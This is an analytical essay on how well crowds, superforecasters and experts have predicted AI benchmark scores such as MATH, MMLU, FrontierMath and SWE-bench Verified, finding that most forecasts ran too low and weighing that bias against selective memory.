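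On the logit scale, the 2021 forecast implied that MATH scores would rise by about 0.7 logits a year until June 2025. They rose by about 1.6 logits a year from August 2021 to January 2025. The crowd expected less than half the actual rate of improvement over the whole period, so Minerva's timing alone doesn't explain the surprise.

The 2022 forecasters did much better. Their median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, which was at least seven points too low, but they were right that the benchmark would be nearly solved by then. They predicted 88% on MMLU in June 2024 and 93% in June 2025. The best models were above 90% by January 2025, so their MMLU forecast was at most a few points off.

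Even in the second year, forecasters sometimes guessed too high. A later copy of Metaculus' MATH question gives a final median of 76.3% for June 2023, when the result was 69.6%. The median had been slightly closer the summer before, at 74%. Half of the final probability lay between 70.7% and 79.5%, just above the result.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced a larger set of forecasts between June and October 2022, covering AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). They answered questions in four stages, and the tournament rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading others with good arguments. They could change their forecasts until 31 October, according to *What do XPT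 forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The participants therefore had four months to take Minerva into account. At first, many of the superforecasters seem not to have known about it. Their early forecast gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, even though Minerva had already scored 50.3%. By the final stage they had raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against expecting too little progress.

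In 2025 the institute graded the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) gives these probabilities for what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
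| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are the probabilities that forecasters had given to the real outcomes. The chance of any exact score, such as 94.83%, is close to zero, so the first three rows presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. On that reading, the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH puts the result at about their 91st percentile, and it was at about the experts' 79th.

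None of the experts' probabilities would be remarkable alone, but all four results were on the high side. If the questions were independent, the chance of four results at least this high would be the product of the individual probabilities, about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts.

The four outcomes weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. If they were as strongly correlated as their separate probabilities allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The true chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent outcomes. The superforecasters' record is therefore hard to explain as bad luck, while the experts' could be the result of one moderately unlikely development, faster progress than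 they expected. A few results from the same years aren't enough to tell whether such misses reflect a general bias.

The experts gave each AI outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Steinhardt had predicted this in 2023 by comparing both groups' forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost identical to his own of 80.7%, but he found their range of likely scores too narrow. He suggested that some of the experts' early advantage on MATH came from having heard about Minerva in time.

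One assumption behind the slow forecasts was that companies wouldn't spend much more on AI. Cotra and Piper report that the experts and the superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Cotra expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts, who were better informed, had begun with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, which seems to have made their estimates on this question less accurate.

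### Would a simple rule have done better?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still didn't beat the trend rule.

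This result is weak evidence about the AI questions. The four outcomes above make up about a tenth of the total. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The best score on MATH, however, rose quickly.

As a rough check, the table compares the second-year forecasts, made in summer 2022 for June 2023. The trend row uses Steinhardt's estimates of past progress, 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU, without his adjustments.

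| Prediction | MATH | MMLU | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19.1 |
| Straight-line trend | 85.1% | 81.9% | 10.0 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% | about 4 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% | 3.9 |
| *Result* | *69.6%* | *86.4%* | |

The no-change rule was by far the worst. The trend rule did about as well as Hypermind on average, but much better on MMLU and much worse on MATH. Steinhardt started from the same trends and improved on the trend rule's forecasts by considering how gains in scores usually slow down and which methods people had yet to try.

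A straight-line forecast also stops making sense as scores rise. At 2.9 points a month, the best MATH score would have reached 100% by the end of 2023. In August 2021 there was almost no trend to extend, because the best score had been 6.9% since the benchmark came out. For the Olympiad question, there was no series of yearly scores for a trend rule to follow, and the no-change rule would have kept predicting that no system would win gold until one did.

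## How accurate were benchmark forecasts made since late 2024?

In late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, began asking people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most of the median forecasts were much more accurate than the 2021 forecast for MATH. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%.

The 421 respondents were an unusual group. Most came through the newsletter and AI Digest's posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes them as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead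 to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Three of the benchmarks have two starting scores in the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and AI Digest later updated the reference figures. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, is scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, so its scores aren't percentages.

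| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

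The four percentage forecasts together implied about 80% of the improvement that followed, measured on the logit scale from the later starting scores, whereas the 2021 crowd had expected less than half the actual pace on MATH. But the errors on individual benchmarks were large and partly cancelled out. Respondents expected about twice the actual improvement on SWE-bench Verified and about half the actual improvement on Cybench.

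Epoch AI looked for the causes in the few dozen explanations that respondents had left. On Cybench, some had argued that the tasks were hard but hadn't extrapolated from past scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about good results, since a high score on a hacking test would suggest that a model was dangerous and attract scrutiny. When a question resolves on published scores, a forecaster has to consider both what models can do and what companies will publish.

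On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to programming, that companies worked specifically on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly in the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI broadly agreed and was puzzled that the score had stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run.

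Faulty tasks are a better explanation, based on OpenAI's February 2026 audit. The audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% was probably higher than any model could score legitimately. The combined figure of 87% doesn't rule out that ceiling, because some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

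The OSWorld forecast missed by 12.6 points, double the 6.3 points first calculated, because the score used for grading was later corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. A model can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, but respondents who gave low forecasts tended to think the tasks needed skill with images, which language models lacked. An update in July 2025 also altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth rely on live data from the web, so the starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

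Even the good results have caveats. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. A few respondents predicted more than 1.82, the highest average score possible according to the survey's background information.

### How FrontierMath came out at 40%

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

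Part of the second error may come from the starting score. OpenAI measured o3's score as 24%, but the question would be settled by Epoch AI's tests, where o3's highest score was about 18.7%. People who reasoned from 24% started roughly five points too high.

Other forecasters overshot by far more. On Metaculus' version of the question, the median forecast of the fifteen people who had answered by February 2025 was 65.7%, and a later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, and still thinks 75% was a reasonable forecast at the time. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a system that could solve both would score about 75%. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether AI can solve it, partly because a model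 can guess the answers to some hard problems from an informal argument.

The Metaculus forecasts in February were too high, but by October traders on Manifold were forecasting too low. About two months before the deadline, they gave a 57% chance that the final score would be below 35%, and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where it ended up.

### Calibration, and who did best

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, and more than a third did so properly. The share of intervals that contained the result was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Pooling all 684 intervals gives 81%, almost exactly what good calibration requires. (The OSWorld share may predate the corrected score.)

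This is encouraging, but there were only five results, and all the forecasters on a question were judged against the same one. The forecasters who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Their accuracy on benchmarks didn't carry over to the survey's question about AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the answer. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion.

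People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did very slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Forecasters who had seen the o3 results had an advantage. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how its staff ranked among 413 forecasters, of whom 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the staff, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before it. So seven of the other 137 early forecasters (about 5%) beat him, compared with 33 of the 275 later ones (12%).

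AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a similar survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover developments up to the end of the year, so it can't be fully graded like the 2025 survey until then.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a broader group of 339 experts each month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About 35% of the experts work in policy, and the rest are split fairly evenly between computer science, industry and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs the panel.

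In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts and members of the public forecast the best FrontierMath score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The question covers only Tiers 1–3, so the saturation of Tier 4 doesn't count. Respondents were told the record at the time, which was 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. The median forecast for the start of 2031 was 75% among experts and 50% among the public.

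Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected saturation by then. That figure is the share of experts whose median forecast was at least 90%, not the probability of saturation. If every expert had a median forecast of 85%, the share would be zero, even if each gave a 40% chance to a score above 90%.

The forecasts already look far too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a best score of 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the last deadline. Todd, a panel member who considers himself more optimistic than most of the panel, first forecast 32%. He says this forecast was for the end of 2026, but the question asked about 1 January 2026, when the score was 40.7%.

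The official result could still be quite different. Under the question's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 42% of the problems. If all those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could score above 58% on the old version, and the experts' forecast of 75% could officially be too high. This outcome is far from certain, because the institute can also ask a panel of experts to settle the question.

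#### Fifteen programming problems

In November and December 2025, the LEAP survey asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

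A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the result less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems. When the survey ran, four models shared the lead with one correct answer each, and together they had solved three different problems. Counted in problems, the experts expected the record to rise from one to two in 2026, and GPT-5.2 raised it to five.

With only 15 problems, luck can change a score a lot. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one model does so is higher, because several companies' models are tested. Still, the median forecast for 2026 is certainly too low, because the Forecasting Research Institute has confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or more. Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15.

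#### METR's task lengths

In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that a model completes 80% of the time. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already 6 minutes above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

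In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December would be a doubling about every seven months, and reaching 8 hours would take only another 1.2 doublings. If the two medians describe the same view, experts expected progress to slow to roughly one doubling every three years. The superforecasters' median for 8 hours was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

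#### Forecasting the forecasters

LEAP has also asked about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people at predicting real events. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' mark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters, objects that the institute's summary differs greatly from its full report. By July the institute had announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). "Matched" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, so AI hasn't clearly beaten the mark yet. But it got close within five months of the forecast, which had allowed about two years for AI to beat the mark.

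### AI 2027, which ran too high

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman within about three years. The scenario includes numbers specific enough to check, and the AI Futures Project checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

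AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the forecast was more than ten points too high after only a few months. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

AI 2027's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon can be judged by its statistical model or by its published graph, which contained an error and rose too steeply. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph and 104% of the pace in a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for what AI 2027 told its readers, since they saw the graph, though 104% is the better guide to whether its reasoning was sound.

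Overall, the AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. In July 2026 the project raised its estimate to about 75%, and Todd now puts it at 70–90%.

These percentages are limited evidence of how accurate the benchmark forecasts were. Of the 15 predictions behind the first grade, seven were about computing power, and others were about topics such as revenue, company valuations and how much AI speeds up research. The project averaged by category to get the 65%, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%.

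Todd points out that AI 2027 shows the course of events its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for some event, at 20%, but spreads most of the remaining 80% over later years. A scenario set in 2027 will then probably turn out too fast, even if every probability is right.

### Who was asked, how far ahead, and from what score

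The table below puts the main forecasts side by side. "At least" marks questions that were still open at the latest score.

| Forecasters | Target | Time ahead | Starting score | Forecast | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | a few months | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 10 months | — | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | about a year | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
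| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | about a year | about 7% | 14% | at least 33% |
| LEAP experts | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 8 months | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | over 5 years | 19% | 75% | 94% on corrected problems |

AI enthusiasts and the expert panel mostly answered different questions, so their accuracy is hard to compare. The one target they shared was FrontierMath at the end of 2025, for which AI Digest's respondents forecast 40%. If Todd's 32% was for that date and most of the panel was below him, the enthusiasts came closer despite answering at least half a year earlier. But one question isn't enough to show that enthusiasts forecast better, and their 40% was partly luck.

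Within LEAP, the experts usually expected faster progress than the public, and so far this has made them more accurate. Todd similarly thinks that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts somewhat underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

How far ahead a forecast looked doesn't explain much of the error among the shorter forecasts. AI 2027 missed by more than ten points over a few months, and AI Digest's median missed by about ten on average over a year. The forecasts for 2030 implied slower progress than the one-year forecasts. The experts were shown a FrontierMath score of 19% and forecast 75%, which implied a rise of about 0.45 logits a year. The score then rose at about 1.5 logits a year for the rest of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, they expected only about 0.3 logits a year between 2026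 and 2030, while AI Digest's respondents, looking one year ahead, had expected about 1.1 logits a year on average.

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low, and both would cause larger errors in forecasts over several years than over one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will see a gain of a few points on a new benchmark as a sign that the benchmark will take a long time to saturate.

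Showing forecasters the current score doesn't prevent these errors, and that score can be out of date or measured differently from the result used to judge the forecast. Some people who took AI Digest's survey reasoned from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%. LEAP's survey gave METR's time horizon as 1.5 hours, which was out of date 18 days after the survey opened.

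Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes how he guards against this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Before using a starting figure, he checks that the question will resolve by the same method that produced the figure. For FrontierMath in AI Digest's survey, this check would have shown that the 24% came from OpenAI, while the result would come from Epoch AI.

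LEAP's record so far probably looks worse than it will in the end. When a question asks for the best score by a given date, a new record can show at any time that a forecast was too low, but nobody can know a forecast was too high until the deadline. All the known misses on open questions will therefore be underestimates, even if half the forecasts later turn out too high. AI Digest's survey for 2025 avoids this problem because all five of its benchmark questions had reached their deadline when Epoch AI graded them.

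## Do forecasters systematically underpredict, or are the misses better remembered?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, but the famous misses make the tendency look stronger than it is. Of thirteen group forecasts whose deadlines have passed, ten were too low. However, three of the four largest errors were on one benchmark, MATH.

### The case for a real bias

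Hypermind's contestants in 2021, the XPT's superforecasters and experts in 2022, and LEAP's experts in 2025 all expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. The organisers recruited and rewarded these forecasters in different ways, so a flaw in one contest can't explain all the misses.

Superforecasters were also further off than experts, giving the XPT's AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. Bad luck alone would not obviously explain why the people who knew most about AI were closer.

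Even very good forecasters have underpredicted AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey for 2025, according to Epoch AI. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that her mid-January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers in 2016, and a larger group in 2022, when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The median forecasts from 2022 were too late for nine milestones and too early for none.

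The nine-to-nothing result is weaker evidence of underprediction than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the answers in 2023. Two of his other findings are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, while well-calibrated forecasters would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, their median forecast for AI beating top poker professionals was 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. Still, five of the nine milestones came from one product, ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed.

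### Why forecasts might come out low

One possible cause is anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. For benchmarks, that number is usually the current score. Alexander found a similar habit with dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone forecast moved three years later, although six years had passed. He suggests that researchers partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, a few for an easy task and decades for a hard one, whatever year it is. Forecasts made this way will be too late whenever progress has brought a task closer than it sounds.

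Another cause is thinking in percentage points instead of logits. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 0.5% to 5% last year. A forecaster who expects the same gain in points will predict 9.5% for next year, while one who expects the same gain in logits will predict 36%. If the logit pace holds, the score will reach 85% the year after that, but adding the latest gain in points to 36% gives only about 66%. A year later, adding the latest gain of 50 points to 85% gives an impossible 135%, while the logit pace gives 98%. Thinking in points should make forecasts too low on new benchmarks and too high on nearly finished ones.

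Forecasters may also assume that AI will change as slowly as most other things they forecast. But in the XPT, they overestimated progress in two other technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

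Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. They may be cautious about new technology in general, a habit that works well on most subjects. The experts' better record on AI may come partly from optimism about their own field as well as from knowledge of it.

The last cause is new methods, which forecasters can't list before someone invents them. In July 2022 nobody could have named o1, which later scored about 95% on MATH. Forecasters can also be too cautious about the known methods they list. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt notes that most of the improvements he had listed for MATH came about within the year, although his median forecast had assumed only some would.

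### The case for selective memory

People retell the 12.7% forecast for MATH because it was so wrong. Few mention that the same forecasters came within 2.3 points on video recognition, or that they expected too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10. AI Digest's median forecast for RE-Bench is also easy to forget because it was nearly right, at 1.1 against a result of 1.13.

Large overshoots are easy to forget too. One X user predicted that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 75% by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded predictions, puts the best score at 37.2%. That error of 1.6 logits is nearly as large as the 1.9 logits by which Hypermind's crowd missed on MATH. One person's post deserves less weight than a crowd's median, but individual sceptics' failed predictions circulate widely as evidence that people underestimate AI.

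Forecasters can also remember a miss as clearer than it was. Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, she decided the prediction had failed. When she graded it for Planned Obsolescence, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

The forecasts also cover the same few benchmarks. Hypermind, Metaculus and the XPT all asked about MATH and MMLU. When Cotra and Piper argued on Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that most experts had been surprised, they had forecasts for only these two. Better language models raise scores on both, so the four misses by Hypermind and the XPT aren't independent evidence. They may all have happened because language models improved faster than either group expected.

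### Metaculus' record on AI

Grading a complete list of forecasts avoids relying on the ones people remember. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) collected all 259 AI questions on the platform and used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. The results were weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

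Most of that evidence came from 41 yes/no questions, nearly all about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. A result that low would have had a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent, but they weren't, since a slow few months for AI could turn several of them into a "no". Their median length was also only 77 days, so they provide little evidence about progress over a year or more.

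Of 16 numeric questions, eight showed faster progress than the crowd expected and eight showed slower. Questions about dates were harder to judge. Six of the seven events that had happened came earlier than the crowd predicted, but we would expect that while most of the questions are still open. Dillon therefore checked the five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and only two had happened.

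Some of the surprises had little to do with AI's abilities. In one case, nobody seemed to have tried to improve a score. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

Two years later, Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) helps to explain Dillon's result. The charity Open Philanthropy had paid for 111 questions about AI, of which 69 had resolved. Prieto looked at where each result fell in the crowd's final forecast and found no bias across the 69 questions as a whole. By subject, however, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant.

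Forecasters can therefore underpredict benchmark scores without underpredicting AI progress in general. An average over all AI questions hides this, because errors on the questions about papers and supercomputers offset the errors on benchmarks. Prieto doubts that some of those other measures have much to do with AI progress. Many of the supercomputers in the official rankings mostly run scientific simulations.

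Other reviews focused more on accuracy than direction. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far*, Hobbhahn (2022) judged the forecasts on 22 Metaculus questions from the same four subject areas to be generally decent. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed 88 of its own numeric AI questions and found about 44% less error than if forecasters had spread their probability evenly over the possible answers. None of these reviews covers the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024.

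### Bias, overconfidence and stale forecasts

A result far above a forecast doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score, and the result is 70%.

- Ana's median is 50%, with a 90% credible interval of 20% to 80%. Her interval contains the result, but if her medians are usually too low, she is biased.
- Ben's median is 66%, with an interval of 64% to 68%. His centre was nearly right, but he was overconfident.
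- Cleo's median is 50%, which was reasonable in January, when the record was 40%. The record reached 60% in March and she never changed her forecast. It was stale.

Telling bias, overconfidence and staleness apart takes many forecasts. If forecasts are biased, most results fall on the same side of the median forecast. If they are overconfident, too many results fall outside the forecast intervals, on both sides. If they are stale, errors grow with the age of the forecast and shrink when forecasters update their forecasts.

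Forecasts on Metaculus' early numeric questions were clearly overconfident. Half the results should have fallen between the forecasts' 25th and 75th percentiles, but Dillon found only two of 16 there. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. Prieto found a similar pattern on the later questions, where the result of an overly optimistic forecast was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

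The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before the results are known. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers about 30 questions, half of which required a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about how an AI system would rank against people in a programming contest, as a percentage from 0 to 100. Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that the ranges for this question were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong, even though they all claimed to be 90% sure and could have answered "0 to 100".

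Carlini found overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected human-level AI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His method can't show whether forecasts run too high or too low, because that depends on the actual results. Forecasters weren't overconfident in AI Digest's survey, where 81% of the 80% credible intervals contained the result, but those forecasts looked only a year ahead, while Carlini asked about 2027 and 2030.

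Two forecasts with the same median can differ a lot in how overconfident they are. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost identical medians, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. *AI forecasting two years in* compares both with a Metaculus forecast from August 2023, which was made with a year's more information. The Metaculus forecast gave a 7% chance that the score would be above Steinhardt's 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would be above the experts'.

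Stale forecasts are harder to detect, because published medians rarely show when each person last updated. One participant in Hypermind's contest wondered whether its poor 2023 results included forecasts made the year before and never changed. That could explain why the MMLU median was so low, but nobody has published the dates needed to check.

Outdated data and bias both lowered the forecasts for AI Digest's question about company revenue. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion, but the actual result was $30.4 billion. So the old figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and expecting too little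 growth accounts for the rest.

### Thirteen closed forecasts

The table below counts each benchmark once per year, using these rules.

- The forecast is a group's median. Individuals and scenarios such as AI 2027 don't count.
- The deadline has passed, because open questions can reveal only underestimates.
- If several groups forecast the same benchmark for the same year, the table uses the forecast made closest to one year before the deadline.
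- The error is the logit of the result minus the logit of the forecast, so a plus sign means the forecast was too low. RE-Bench scores count as shares of 1.82, the highest possible average.

| Benchmark and year | Forecasters | Forecast | Best score | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU, 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2, 2022 | Hypermind | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
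| Adversarial CIFAR-10, 2022 | Hypermind | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |
| MATH, 2023 | Metaculus | 74% | 69.6% | −0.22 |
| MMLU, 2023 | Metaculus | about 82% | 86.4% | +0.33 |
| MATH, 2024 | XPT experts | 80% | 94.8% | +1.52 |
| MATH, 2025 | Metaculus | 88% | at least 94.8% | at least +0.91 |
| Cybench, 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.07 |
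| FrontierMath, 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |

Ten of the thirteen forecasts were too low and three were too high. If the questions were independent and errors in either direction were equally likely, ten or more would be too low about 5% of the time. Five of the errors were small, at under a quarter of a logit, or about six percentage points for a score near 50%. Of the other eight, seven were too low.

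The average error was +0.46 logits, or about 11 percentage points for a benchmark near 50%. MATH accounts for more than two thirds of the total error. Without it, the average falls to +0.21 logits, or about five points.

Merging linked questions weakens the result further. MATH and MMLU in 2022 can count as one surprise about language models, and their 2023 results as one result of GPT-4. The 2024 and 2025 rows for MATH can be merged because they depend on the same record of 94.8%. The five AI Digest questions can also be merged, because they had the same respondents and mostly depended on the same new models. With the two vision benchmarks kept separate, that leaves six results, with average errors of +1.19, +0.06, +1.21, +0.23, +0.12 and −0.18. Five of the six are positive, but if positive and negative errors were equally likely, at least five would be positive about 11% of the time. Only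 two of the errors are large, and both involve MATH.

Other reasonable choices would also change the count. Eleven of the thirteen forecasts would be too low if the table used Hypermind's forecasts for 2023 instead of Metaculus', and nine would be if it used Metaculus' forecast for FrontierMath instead of AI Digest's. The table leaves out the XPT's questions on MMLU and QuALITY because the institute's summary gives probabilities for them instead of medians. Both of those forecasts were probably too low as well.

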